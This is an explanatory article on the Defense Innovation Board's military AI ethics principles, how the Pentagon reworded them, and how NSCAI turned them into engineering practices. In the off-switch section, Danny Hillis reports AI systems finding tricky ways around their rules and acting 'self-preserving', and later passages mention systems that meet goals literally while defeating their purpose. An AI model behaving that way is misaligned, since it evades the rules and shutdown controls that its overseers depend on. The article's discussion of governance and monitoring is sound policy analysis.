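# The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence and the Defense Innovation Board's AI Ethics Principles

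## Two advisory bodies with one chairman

The Defense Innovation Board and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) were panels of outside experts that advised the United States government on technology. The Board, founded in 2016, advised the leaders of the Department of Defense. The Commission, which Congress created in 2018, reported to Congress and the President until it closed in 2021. Eric Schmidt, Google's chief executive from 2001 to 2011, chaired both, and his terms overlapped for roughly two years.

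Neither the Board nor the Commission could order the Pentagon to do anything. In October 2019 the Board proposed five ethics principles for military AI: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The Secretary of Defense adopted them in February 2020 with altered wording. The Commission then treated the adopted version as settled and wrote engineering and management practices for carrying it out.

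### How each began and ended

The Pentagon set up the Board to bring the habits of the technology industry into a department that struggles to turn research into equipment. Its members over the years included Michael Bloomberg and the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, according to Defense One's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding* (2026). The Pentagon adopted several of the Board's ideas, including a move to large-scale cloud computing. The Board was a "discretionary" committee, meaning that no statute required it to exist. The Secretary of Defense appointed its members, and the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering sponsored it.

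A Secretary of Defense could therefore dismiss the Board's members by memo, and two Secretaries did. In early 2021 Lloyd Austin ordered a review of the Pentagon's advisory committees through the Department of Defense's *DoD Advisory Committees* memo. As part of it, he suspended nearly all the committees and ended most members' service, including that of the Board's members. The Board later resumed work, and *Trump's Pentagon should expand innovation hub, tech panel says* (Albon, 2025) reported that in January 2025 it was urging a bigger budget for the Pentagon office that works with commercial technology firms. Three months later Pete Hegseth dismissed the committees' members again, asking for "fresh thinking" in the Department of Defense's *Concluding Service of DoD Advisory Committee Members* (2025).

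This time the Board returned as part of a new body. On January 29, 2026, the War Department (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, announced that Hegseth was merging it with the much older Defense Science Board to form a Science, Technology and Innovation Board. By May the department had appointed 33 members and given the new board its first tasks, which concern a missile test site at Kwajalein Atoll and the delivery of software. The appointees include none of the twelve Defense Innovation Board members who took part in the 2019 vote on the principles and none of the Commission's fifteen members.

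The Commission had a firmer legal basis than the Board but did not last as long. Congress created it in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019 as an independent, temporary body within the executive branch. Its fifteen members counted as federal employees and served until it closed. *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia on the Commission's secrecy, describes its job as considering how to "advance the development of artificial intelligence" for national security and defense. The Commission was due to close in October 2020, but Congress extended it by a year. It delivered its final report in March 2021 and dissolved that October.

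Much of the Commission's leadership continued its work in a private organization. Schmidt, vice chairman Robert Work (a former deputy secretary of defense) and executive director Ylli Bajraktari formed the Special Competitive Studies Project with money from a Schmidt family fund. Winters (2022), in *Playing Both Sides*, called it a "privatized version of the AI Commission". Schmidt founded it in 2021, according to the Berggruen Institute's *Eric E. Schmidt*, so there was hardly a gap between the two.

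### The people they shared

Secretary of Defense Ash Carter picked Schmidt to lead the Board. *Eric Schmidt’s Hidden Influence Over US Defense Spending*, an article by the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project, dates his term there from 2016 to 2020 and his term at the Commission from 2018 to 2021. He was serving on both bodies when the Board voted on the principles and when the Pentagon adopted them four months later.

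Schmidt's role in developing the principles was modest and is fairly well documented. The Pentagon asked for the work in July 2018, and he assigned it to the Board's Science and Technology Subcommittee. The subcommittee's members wrote the text with Heather Roff, an outside expert attached to the Board for the project. Board member Michael McQuade presented the principles at Georgetown University on October 31, 2019. Schmidt joined the discussion and called the vote, and the Board approved the principles unanimously, according to the Defense Innovation Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2019).

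Only Schmidt appears both among the twelve voting members in those minutes and among the fifteen commissioners named in NSCAI's *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* (2020). The minutes cover only the members who took part that day, so this comparison could miss someone who was absent. Joshua Marcuse headed the Board's staff, and Bajraktari headed the Commission's. One commissioner, the venture capitalist Gilman Louie, was a consultant to the Board but not a member. In 2019 he co-wrote its paper on 5G networks with Milo Medin, a Google vice president who was a Board member. Their work together was unrelated to ethics, but it suggests that the two bodies drew on a small circle of people.

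The second appendix of the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles*, the long supporting document behind the proposal, describes how the Board worked and shows other links to the Commission. In August 2018 the Pentagon formed an informal Principles and Ethics Working Group, which met monthly to help the Board gather information. The Board listed the Commission among the group's roughly 25 organizations, which it loosely described as "within DoD", though the Commission was not part of the department. Congress created the Commission also in August 2018, so it presumably joined some time after the group began.

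Three commissioners appear in the appendix. William Mark of the research institute SRI International took part in one of the Board's consultative sessions, while Work, of the Center for a New American Security, and Jason Matheny, of Georgetown University, gave interviews. The Board listed them under these affiliations and did not mention their connection to the Commission.

The listings show that the Commission was represented in the working group while the Board was drafting, and that three of its members had a chance to give their views. They are not evidence that the Commission influenced the text. The Board recorded neither who represented the Commission in the group nor what that person argued, and it stated that the people it consulted "do not necessarily endorse" the outcome. The Board needed that disclaimer because the 38 named participants in the consultative sessions included an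 organizer from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a ban on autonomous weapons. The organizer's participation does not imply that the Campaign approved of the Pentagon's principles. The safest reading is that the Commission was already familiar with the principles when it had to decide what to do with them.

The Board, in turn, used the Commission's work. At the same October 2019 meeting, about an hour before it turned to ethics, the Board voted on a plan to prepare the armed forces for AI. Jennifer Pahlka and Adam Grant, the members who presented the personnel side of that plan, drew on the Commission's model of the AI workforce.

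### The conflict-of-interest dispute

Schmidt's critics objected mainly to what he owned. Winters, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, listed his stakes in Rebellion Defense, which sells AI to the military, in the AI company Abacus.AI, in an Alphabet spinoff working on AI and quantum technology, and in the hedge fund D. E. Shaw, of which he held 20 percent. Schmidt's financial disclosure form to the Commission ran to 38 pages. EPIC (2021) noted that such forms are usually no longer than about a dozen pages. The Commission withheld all of it from the public. Winters also objected that executives of Google, Oracle and Amazon, all regular bidders for defense contracts, sat on a Commission that was telling Congress to spend more on AI.

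In October 2022, CNBC reported that Schmidt had helped write AI legislation without publicly disclosing his investments in AI start-ups. A week later, the news site Protocol reported on his venture capital firm, Innovation Endeavors. Senator Elizabeth Warren raised both stories in a letter to Austin on December 13. The Office of Senator Warren (2022) wrote that Schmidt had a "clear conflict of interest" because the Commission's recommendations could send money to him and to business partners who had together put more than $2 billion into AI companies.

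Warren took her details from press reports. Innovation Endeavors had invested in Rebellion Defense, which the Air Force had picked to receive up to $950 million in contracts for a battle-management system, and in Duality Technologies, which won contracts from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA while Schmidt was still chairing the Commission. Schmidt had also personally invested in Beacon, a logistics company that uses AI. Warren set these investments beside the Commission's advice to double federal spending on AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026, and Schmidt's remark that the Commission had helped get one bill "modified by $200 billion".

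She also returned to an older complaint about the Board. In 2019 ProPublica had reported that Schmidt's seat on the Board let him see how the Pentagon used image recognition services, and that a year later Google won a $17 million Pentagon subcontract to provide them. Roma Laster, a former Board employee, had raised concerns about how close Schmidt was to the Pentagon.

Warren did not say that any of this broke a rule, and neither Winters nor the Tech Transparency Project identified a violation. Warren asked Austin ten questions, including whether Schmidt had received waivers, whether anyone had told him to step aside from a decision or sell the Beacon stake, and whether the Pentagon had referred any concerns to its inspector general. She also acknowledged that Schmidt had disclosed Beacon to the government, which narrows the charge considerably, since officials knew about it even though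 the public did not. The statute she cited bars part-time advisers from taking part in any "particular matter" that affects their finances, and a general call for more research money fits that phrase much less well than a contract award would.

By then the Pentagon had reviewed its boards once. Austin's 2021 memo required new appointments to comply with federal statutes and regulations, and Warren had commended him for suspending the boards. But he said the review was needed to check that each committee was of value and fit the department's strategic priorities. He did not mention conflicts of interest, so the review does not answer her concerns about them.

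There is a decent case for having people like Schmidt on such panels. Warren herself granted that advisory boards can give agencies valuable advice. In 2018 a large share of the people who had built AI systems at scale worked for, or had grown rich from, a handful of companies, and a commission that excluded them would have known less about its subject. But this argument supports membership better than it supports secrecy about holdings, and it does not explain why one investor needed to chair both bodies.

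The most concrete worry is about a fund formed after the Commission's final report. The report recommended a public-private investment consortium modelled on In-Q-Tel, the venture fund with close ties to the CIA. Late in 2021, several of Schmidt's associates formed America's Frontier Fund, with Louie as chief executive. The Tech Transparency Project argued that the fund appeared to fill the role the Commission had described. A draft press release named Schmidt among the fund's directors and anchor funders, though the board list on its website did not include him. The Tech Transparency Project could show an opportunity for profit, but not that anyone had profited.

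All of these charges concern spending advice and contracts. Warren's letter doesn't mention the ethics principles, and none of these critics accused Schmidt of softening them to suit his portfolio. Winters came closest, complaining that the Commission "paid lip service to democratic values" while giving Congress no specific proposals to protect individuals from AI, but that complaint is about the Commission's priorities, not the Board's drafting. As an investor in military AI, Schmidt would gain if the public came to trust it, and the Board did argue that responsible development would help build such trust. But that motive would favor having principles, perhaps even good ones, and the text came from a subcommittee and an outside scholar before a dozen members voted on it in front of an audience.

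### Open meetings and a lawsuit

The Board met before an audience because the Federal Advisory Committee Act requires panels like it to announce their meetings, open them to the public and publish their records. For the October 2019 meeting, the Board's thirteenth public session, 335 people registered to attend in person and 142 watched online. Members of the public could speak for two minutes each, but Board members were not allowed to reply. The expert consultations, however, were closed to the public, and several participants asked the Board to withhold their names.

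The Commission, by contrast, began by working almost entirely in private. It held 13 meetings and received more than 100 briefings during 2019, according to Access Reports (2019). EPIC asked the Pentagon for the Commission's records in February 2019. In September it asked the Commission directly for its records and access to its meetings, and sued two weeks later.

In December 2019 Judge Trevor McFadden held that the Commission was an agency subject to the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to request existing documents, and the Commission started releasing records the next month. The government then argued that because the Commission was an agency, it could not also be an advisory committee, which must by law open its meetings. McFadden rejected that argument on June 1, 2020. He compared the Commission to the two-faced Roman god Janus and ruled that Congress had made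 it subject to both laws.

McFadden dismissed EPIC's claims under a third law, the Administrative Procedure Act, which defines "agency" more narrowly. To meet that definition, a body needs substantial independent authority, and he looked mainly for the power to investigate or to make final and binding decisions. Although the Commission had to answer to the public as agencies do, it did not qualify because it could only give advice.

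The Commission complied quickly. Its spokesperson told FedScoop that it had filed a charter as an advisory committee, and it held its first public plenary meeting on July 20, 2020, five months after the Pentagon adopted the principles. That same month, it published the first version of its Key Considerations, a list of practices meant to put the principles into effect. The Commission presumably did much of the preparation for that list before it opened its meetings to the public.

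## The five principles, as proposed and as adopted

### Why the Pentagon wanted principles

In 2018 some 4,000 Google employees petitioned against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone imagery and identify suspected militants. Google then said it would not renew the contract and promised never to develop AI for weapons. Klare (2019), in *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines*, linked the Board's assignment to this protest. The Pentagon needed Silicon Valley's engineers and feared that more of them would refuse to help, so Defense Secretary Jim Mattis asked the Board for ethical recommendations.

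In its supporting document, the Defense Innovation Board said it wanted to repair the Pentagon's weakened ties with universities and private companies, which fits Klare's account, and to help shape international norms before authoritarian governments did. Congress soon added a legal reason when the act that created the Commission called for ethical policies on military AI. That duty fell to the director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), the office that coordinated the Pentagon's AI work.

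### How the Board worked

The Defense Innovation Board's study took 15 months. The Board held closed sessions with experts at Harvard in January 2019, at Carnegie Mellon in March and at Stanford in April, where so many people signed up that it split them into two groups. It also held public listening sessions at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, but had to cancel the one at Harvard because a government shutdown had closed the office that publishes the required notices. By its own count, the Board drew on more than 100 experts and almost 200 pages of public comments.

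The guests disagreed about whether the military should use AI at all. They included Dario Amodei, then research director at OpenAI; Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist; John Allen, a retired general; Neil Davison of the International Committee of the Red Cross; and Marta Kosmyna of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Klare also represented the Arms Control Association, which submitted a statement asking that autonomous systems shut down automatically when they lose contact with their operators.

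The Board also tested its drafts on the people who would have to apply them. More than 20 generals, admirals and senior civilians "cross-examined" the text. The testing included a classified "red team" session, in which participants look for a proposal's weak points, and a tabletop exercise built on realistic scenarios. The Department of Defense (2019) noted that people from the intelligence agencies and universities joined these exercises. The Board began with 25 draft principles and ended with five, according to Federal News Network's *Defense Innovation Board seeks ‘off switch’ to keep rogue AI in check*. The Board wrote that the officers' comments had helped it protect ethical use "without compromising mission effectiveness", so it had considered military needs well before the Pentagon reworded the principles.

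### What each principle requires

The principles cover every military use of AI, from weapons to personnel records. That made them much broader than the main existing policy, Directive 3000.09 of 2012, which governs weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. The Board took care to distinguish AI from autonomous weapons, since some autonomous weapons contain no AI and most military AI has nothing to do with weapons.

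Under the responsible principle, human beings exercise "appropriate levels of judgment" and remain responsible for an AI system's development, deployment, use and outcomes. The Board reasoned that an AI system is a tool with no legal or moral standing, so responsibility has to rest with people, and it described three layers of responsibility. The people who design, buy and test a system are responsible before it reaches the field. Commanders and operators are responsible during fighting, but only if they know enough about how the system behaves to make an informed choice. Afterwards, individuals are accountable under military justice, and the United States itself is accountable under international law for wrongful acts. The Board worried that the government's existing practice of protecting some contractors against claims by third parties may encourage them to take more risks.

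The word "appropriate" came from Directive 3000.09. American diplomats had defended it in 2016, arguing that no single level of human judgment suits every weapon because the right level depends on factors such as how close civilians are. The Board kept the word and added that commanders need time to back out of an escalating confrontation, which they might not have if AI systems are reacting to an enemy's AI systems. The Board suggested military versions of the "circuit breakers" that halt trading on stock exchanges, such as limits on the force a system may use or extra layers of authorization.

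The equitable principle deals with unintended bias. The Board avoided the usual word, "fair", because the Pentagon does not want its fights to be fair. It expected the principle to matter more in offices than in combat, and its main example was civilian. In 2016 a judge ruled that Idaho had arbitrarily deprived disabled adults of benefits by using an automated formula, which turned out to be based on flawed data. The Board admitted that the formula may not have been AI. Software trained on past promotions could treat soldiers just as badly. The Board did want targeting systems to be biased toward enemy combatants as targets and away from civilians.

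Traceability mostly means keeping records. The Board recommended "datasheets" for datasets, which describe how the data was collected, from whom, and what uses it suits. It also said the Pentagon should log who uses a deployed system and why, partly to catch people applying it to jobs it was not built for. Systems that keep learning from live data are harder to trace because nobody can track everything they have taken in. The Board suggested testing these regularly with hypothetical cases, which would at least leave a history of how they behaved.

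A reliable system has an explicit "domain of use", and the Pentagon tests its safety, security and robustness within that domain for as long as the system exists. The Board warned that traditional methods are insufficient for software that keeps learning, and that some checks would have to run while the system was operating. It added that adequate testing "may in fact be impossible" where several AI systems work together, because they can meet too many different situations. The Board proposed matching the effort to the risk, with perhaps no assurance at all where nobody's life, well-being or property is at risk.

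The governable principle partly addresses the remaining case, where the stakes are high and the tests are poor. The Board assumed that AI systems will fail, sometimes in surprising ways, and wanted designers to list the likely failures, isolate faulty parts and make safe interruption possible. A system should also detect when it has left its domain of use and then either consult a person or stop. The Board wrote that the Pentagon should not use a system if deploying it could lead to unintended harmful outcomes. This is the firmest prohibition in the chapter, but it appears only in the explanation of the principle.

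### The off switch

Governability also caused the only real argument when the Board met to vote on October 31, 2019. The draft it considered that morning called for systems able to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended escalatory or other behavior". Breaking Defense's *Ethical AI For War?* (2019) pointed out that this meant more than an off switch, since it suggested that military AI should notice its own faults, which AI could not yet do.

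Danny Hillis, a computer scientist on the Board, wanted the text to say explicitly that a human could shut a system down. He said that AI systems he had worked with had discovered "very tricky ways around the rules" he set for them, and that some of this behavior was "kind of self-preserving". He considered this one of the most dangerous things about AI. Medin thought the existing wording already allowed for human shutdown, but said Hillis "felt very strongly that the word human should be in there". The Board settled on "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" and passed the principles by voice vote, Defense Daily reported.

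The amendment did less than Hillis's argument might suggest, because the "or" lets an automatic cutoff satisfy the principle even if no person can shut the system off. McQuade confirmed that the wording was neutral on whether a human, ordinary software or another AI should control the cutoff. Medin favored something simple and separate from the AI, such as conventional software with predictable rules, or hardware that makes certain actions physically impossible. Schmidt took a stronger line at the meeting, describing a limit that "should not be crossed" because crossing it would violate human control. The supporting document is less strict and acknowledges that humans cannot be in the loop all the time. Brookings' *Assessing ethical AI principles in defense* identified the underlying problem that a weapon slow enough for a person to interrupt may be too slow to be useful.

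The Board also chose not to call for every AI system to be capable of complete shutdown. In a footnote, it said that the military already has weapons it cannot turn off or recall after a certain point, and that a stricter standard for AI "could constrain the Department".

### What the Pentagon changed

Secretary of Defense Mark Esper adopted the principles on February 21, 2020, according to a later Department of Defense memo, and officials announced them on February 24. The five principles kept their proposed names, but the wording of each changed. The table compares the main phrases that changed, with the adopted text taken from the department's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*.

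| Principle | Proposed, October 2019 | Adopted, February 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | "Human beings" are responsible for "development, deployment, use, and outcomes" | "DoD personnel" use judgment "and care" and are responsible for "development, deployment, and use" |
| Equitable | "avoid unintended bias" that would "inadvertently cause harm to persons" | "minimize unintended bias in AI capabilities" |
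| Traceable | "technical experts" have an appropriate understanding | "relevant personnel" have an appropriate understanding |
| Reliable | "domain of use"; tests of "safety, security, and robustness" | "well-defined uses"; tests of "safety, security, and effectiveness" |
| Governable | "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" after "unintended escalatory or other behavior" | "ability to disengage or deactivate" after "unintended behavior" |

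Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the JAIC's director, said lawyers had made most of the changes so that the language would suit the department, and that "the spirit and intent" of the Board's version had survived. Navy Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence* (2020) reported only one change that he defended on its merits. He said "relevant personnel", which replaced "technical experts", covered more people.

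He had a point, because the Board had argued that commanders and operators must understand their systems, yet its traceable principle mentioned only experts. The new wording corrects that omission, although someone still has to decide who counts as "relevant personnel". However, the Pentagon dropped the Board's demand for an engineering discipline "sufficiently advanced" to make such understanding possible.

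The loss of "outcomes" matters most. An official can follow every procedure for using a system and still be in charge when it causes a disaster. With "outcomes" in the text, that official would have found it harder to use the procedures as a defense. McQuade had explained the principle this way, telling reporters that nobody would be able to say "the machine screwed up". The change creates no immunity, because the law of war still applies to what happens. But it weakens the principle, and the added duty of "care" does not make up for it, because care is also about conduct. The switch from "human beings" to "DoD personnel" is easier to defend because the Pentagon can give orders only to its own people, though the Board had wanted contractors to think about responsibility as well.

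"Minimize" is a weaker commitment than "avoid", but a more realistic one, since the Board itself had written that every system carries some bias from the choice of data and measures. The adopted text is broader in one respect, because it covers unintended bias whether or not it harms someone.

Replacing "robustness" with "effectiveness" weakens the principle, because an effective system can still fail when the data are strange or an enemy is trying to fool it. Much of the Board's chapter on reliability is about those conditions. "Security" still covers some of them, and a tester could interpret "effectiveness" broadly, but the text no longer requires robustness.

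The governable principle lost the words that Hillis had fought for and ended up close to the draft he had objected to. Strictly, the change was small, because "human or automated" never guaranteed that a human could switch a system off, but it did remove the principle's only mention of a person. Dropping "escalatory" does not narrow the principle, since "unintended behavior" includes unintended escalation, but it does remove a warning. Klare had said that arms controllers cared most about this principle because of the danger of escalation in a nuclear crisis. "Unintended consequences", which replaced "harm or disruption", is if anything broader.

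### The twelve recommendations

The Board had sent twelve recommendations with the principles, and the recommendations contained most of the practical advice. The Board wanted the Pentagon to issue the principles formally, as lasting policy. It asked for a senior steering committee, reporting to the Deputy Secretary of Defense, to make sure AI projects were consistent with the principles. It also called for better testing and evaluation, with new facilities and procedures where the existing ones fell short.

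The Board also asked the JAIC to draw up a taxonomy of AI uses, sorted by ethical, safety and legal risk, so that the military could move quickly with mature technology in low-risk uses and more slowly elsewhere. Brookings rightly considered this among the Board's "most thoughtful and most consequential" proposals. The principles depend on words like "appropriate", and the Board had said that the amount of testing should vary with the stakes. Without an agreed way of ranking the stakes, each program office would have to judge them for itself.

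The remaining eight recommendations were more routine. The Board proposed developing AI engineering as a profession, training people of all ranks, and setting benchmarks that compare AI with human performance. It wanted research on making AI results reproducible and on deterrence and escalation, as well as a university program to research how to implement the principles. The JAIC would check that the principles were being implemented properly and hold an annual conference on AI safety.

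The Pentagon took up some of this immediately, putting the JAIC in charge of coordinating implementation and leaving the detailed guidance to an AI Executive Steering Group. Officials would not say who belonged to the steering group, according to Nextgov's *DOD releases first AI ethics principles*.

### Criticism

The principles do not ban any weapon. Breaking Defense noted that they could conceivably permit a "killer robot", provided that the humans who designed and commanded it were held responsible for what it did. The principles also do not expressly rule out letting AI run American nuclear command along the lines of Russia's "dead hand" system. The supporting document discusses a proposal to do this and reports that both Shanahan and Robert Work, the Commission's vice chairman, personally thought such systems should not be deployed.

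The Board replied that the law of war already covers AI, because its rules bind people and not machines. A commander may not use a weapon that picks its own targets if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. The commander may also have to take precautions, such as having the weapon deactivate itself after a set time. The Board added that its principles were meant neither to "gloss over contentious issues nor restrict the Department's capabilities". This is a good answer to people who fear that AI weapons would operate outside the law, but it barely addresses the concerns of campaigners who want a treaty, because they object to what the law allows.

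The Board also put a lot of trust in the Pentagon's record. It called the department "a deeply ethical organization" and cited more than five decades of nuclear-powered warships without a reactor accident. But the Navy knows how to test its reactors, and the Board had just explained at length why the same isn't true of many AI systems.

Other critics said the principles lacked a means of enforcement. Gregg (2019), in *Pentagon advisory board releases principles for ethical use of artificial intelligence*, noted that the Board's text was only advice. Adoption made the principles department policy, and officials promised not to field anything that failed to meet them. Officials were more tentative with contractors. Shanahan wanted to use "non-obligatory language in contracts" to ask companies how they would follow the principles, and said, "I'm not suggesting enforcement at the beginning of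 it."

PBS's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* reports that the sociologist Lucy Suchman, who had taken part in the Board's consultations, worried about "ethics-washing" and objected that "appropriate" was too open to interpretation. Shanahan said that the breadth was intentional. Breadth is reasonable in a one-page statement covering everything from maintenance schedules to missiles, provided someone then writes the detailed rules, which nobody had done by February 2020. Officials acknowledged that they still needed to work out "who is held responsible" between the writing of the software and its use in the field.

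## How the Commission turned the principles into practices

### First responses to the Board

The Commission first commented on the Board's principles in November 2019, within a week of the Board's vote and three months before the Pentagon adopted them. NSCAI's *Interim Report* (2019) commended the Board and urged other agencies to go through a similar exercise. It called principles "an essential first step" and said each organization would then need processes for carrying them out. The Commission planned to help by looking for gaps in existing procedures and recommending policies, technical standards, research and training.

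The commissioners thought this work could start at once because nearly everyone already wanted AI to be trustworthy, auditable and free of unwanted bias. They postponed more divisive questions, including autonomous weapons. But they favored developing military AI. They worried that debate would "paralyze AI development" and argued that holding back raised as many ethical problems as going ahead. Breaking Defense (2019) called the report "full-throated" in its defense of autonomous military systems and noted that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in it. "Full-throated" is a fair description of the tone, though the commissioners also wrote that they wanted to hear from different sides before judging lethal autonomous weapons.

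By March 2020 the Pentagon had adopted its version of the principles. NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) called this "an important step" and made six recommendations on ethics, the most detailed of which concerned record-keeping. The Commission reasoned that accountability requires auditable systems, and that auditing requires traceability, one of the Pentagon's principles. Traceability requires records of the data, the model and the connections between the parts of a system. The Commission wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards, to lead the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security in agreeing on a single way to keep these records.

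The records for datasets would hold nearly the same information as the Board's "datasheets". But the Commission pointed to a documentation project run by the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and nonprofits, so the two bodies may have drawn on the same research. The memo does cite the Board's supporting document on a smaller matter, a DARPA urban reconnaissance program in which lawyers and ethicists worked alongside engineers.

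### The gap between principles and practice

On July 22, 2020, the Commission published *Key Considerations for Responsible Development & Fielding of Artificial Intelligence*. The Commission observed that some agencies had no principles, and that those with principles could find them hard to translate into concrete actions. There were also no broadly accepted standards for building systems that fit the principles. An engineer told to make a system "reliable" still needs to know how many errors to allow, under what conditions to count them, and whom to tell when the number rises.

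The Commission addressed its list to at least the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, the FBI and the departments of Homeland Security, Energy, State, and Health and Human Services. It wanted the practices to cover systems that agencies buy as well as those they build, and it wanted procurement officials to require bidders to state goals in line with the practices. This was firmer than the voluntary approach the JAIC's director had favored in February. The list was still only advice, and the Commission said agencies should remain free to write their own policies.

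Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, led the Commission's work on ethics. The other commissioners working on it were Jason Matheny, whom the Board had interviewed for its own study; Mignon Clyburn, a former member of the Federal Communications Commission; and José-Marie Griffiths, president of Dakota State University. Horvitz later published a version of the Commission's list of practices with Jessica Young, Rama Elluru and Chuck Howell. That paper, *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), describes the practices as a minimum.

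### The five categories

The first category, values and law, covers privacy, fairness, human rights and the law of war. Its most useful advice concerns engineering choices that look purely technical. Suppose an image classifier examines an area that contains 100 military vehicles and many civilian ones. With a low alert threshold, it might find 90 of the 100 but also flag 30 civilian vehicles. With a higher threshold, it might find only 70 but flag just five civilian vehicles. Recall, the share of real targets found, falls from 90 to 70 percent, while precision, the share of alerts that are correct, rises from 75 to 93 percent. Whoever sets the threshold decides how many wrongly flagged civilian vehicles to accept in exchange for finding more targets. The Commission wanted agencies to document such trade-offs and set limits on "disallowed outcomes".

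The engineering practices deal with records, security and failure. Some failures are caused deliberately by an enemy, who may contaminate the training data or extract secrets from a model with carefully chosen questions. Others are accidental. A system may work well where engineers tested it but badly elsewhere, or it may meet its goal literally but defeat the purpose. Danny Hillis had warned the Board about this last problem. The Commission recommended using red teams to look for both kinds of failure.

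System performance covers testing and maintenance, including what happens when several AI systems work together. The longer version of the list, in NSCAI's *Second Quarter Recommendations*, gives the example of a targeting chain in which one system tracks and classifies objects, another ranks them as targets, and a third matches targets with weapons. Improving one system can make the whole chain worse if the others depend on its old behavior. The Board had doubted that anyone could test such combinations adequately. The Commission agreed that developers cannot foresee them all, for instance when a commander connects a system to an ally's at short notice, and it wanted to leave some of the checking to monitoring during use. This is probably unavoidable, but it means some faults will first appear in the field.

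For human-AI teaming, the Commission asked agencies to define what people do at each stage and to assign those jobs to specific individuals. It said systems should show how certain their results are. It also said designers should be careful about how they present information, since research for the intelligence agencies had found that the order in which analysts see evidence can sway their conclusions. The Commission warned against "unjustified reliance on humans in the loop" as a safeguard, because people often approve a computer's results out of habit, without checking them.

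Accountability, the last category, starts with naming the people responsible for each system and its parts. If a soldier uses an AI weapon and the result violates the law of war, a tribunal should be able to reconstruct what happened from the system's records. The Commission also called for audits, a channel such as an ombudsman for reporting irresponsible uses of AI, and a way for people to appeal a system's decisions. It acknowledged that this traceability would make systems more expensive, and noted that no external body existed specifically to oversee AI in national security.

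In several places the practices are closer to the Board's proposal than to the text the Pentagon adopted. The Pentagon had removed "outcomes" from the responsible principle, but the Commission wanted agencies to specify who would answer for "specific system outcomes". The Pentagon had also replaced robustness with effectiveness, but the Commission included robustness among its engineering practices. It also defined a reliable system as one that performs as intended within its "domain of use", the Board's phrase. Engineers commonly use these terms, so the overlap does not prove that the Commission deliberately restored the Board's text. On traceability, however, the Commission kept the Pentagon's wording and wrote about what "relevant personnel" need to understand.

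### Matching practices to principles

The Commission's staff also drew up a table for the July memo, with the recommended practices down the side and the Pentagon's five adopted principles across the top. An X marks where a practice helps carry out a principle. The staff reported that every practice served at least one principle and every principle had at least one practice.

A similar table appears on page 244 of the October 2020 report, in Annex C, which belongs to a chapter on international cooperation. By then NSCAI was using the comparison for diplomacy. It presented the Pentagon's principles as a basis for trust among NATO members and used the table to show which practices would help allied systems work together. The footnote cites the Pentagon's announcement of the principles, so the table is formally linked to the adopted text, and to the Board only through that text.

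An X in the table means only that a practice is relevant to a principle. An agency could follow the practice and still not do enough to meet the principle. The same organization also wrote the practices and marked the table. The table is more useful as an index, because an official who has promised that a system will be "governable" can look down that column to find out what to ask the engineers.

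### An example: making a system governable

Under the governable principle, systems should be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people should be able to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. The match below is reconstructed from the wording of the practices and does not reproduce the marks in Annex C. It uses the example of an imagined engineer working on the Commission's targeting chain.

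| Part of the principle | Matching practice | What the engineer would do |
|---|---|---|
| Define unintended behavior | Document trade-offs and disallowed outcomes | Write down acceptable error rates, operating conditions and results that the system must never produce |
| Detect it in one component | Monitor performance continuously | Log how each component performs, compare the logs with the written limits and look for unusual patterns |
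| Detect it between components | Test combined systems | Put extreme and misleading inputs through each connection, and repeat the tests after every update |
| Warn someone | Show confidence and uncertainty | Alert the operator when conditions differ from the training data or when results conflict |
| Disengage or deactivate | Set rules for handoff and train operators | Decide when control passes and to whom, then rehearse it in realistic conditions |
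| Find out what went wrong | Keep audit logs and name responsible people | Preserve a record that investigators can use and that connects decisions to individuals |

The other rows depend on the first, because a monitor cannot detect "unintended" behavior until someone has written down what the system should do. Suppose the engineer sets a limit of 5 percent false alarms for the classifier. If the rate reaches 9 percent after a unit moves from open desert into a city, the monitor can report that the classifier has exceeded its limit.

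Handing control between a person and a machine is harder. The Commission warned that people may freeze when a machine unexpectedly gives them control, because they need time to take in the situation. The machine may also misread what the person is trying to do. An engineer would therefore have to measure how long trained operators take to respond and decide what the system does in the meantime. The Commission called for a policy on these questions but left the answers to the agency.

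Some weapons leave no time for a handoff. The Commission noted that since the 1980s the military has had defensive systems, such as the Navy's Phalanx gun, that react to airborne threats faster than a person could. An operator can switch such a weapon off before or after an engagement but cannot correct a mistake during one. The engineer would need automatic limits, which are closer to the simple, separate cutoff Milo Medin had wanted at the Board's meeting than to the human switch Hillis had argued for.

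### What the final report added

All fifteen commissioners approved the final report, which the Commission delivered on March 1, 2021. The report included an updated version of the Key Considerations as an appendix. Horvitz and colleagues wrote that the Key Considerations had been instrumental in developing two of the report's chapters.

Chapter 7 is about "justified confidence", a term from an international engineering standard. Under that standard, people need good grounds for confidence before they depend on a system, and stronger grounds the more they depend on it. In its summary of the chapter, *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, the Commission asked officials how much confidence in the machine is enough in the circumstances. The Board had similarly proposed matching the amount of testing to the risk.

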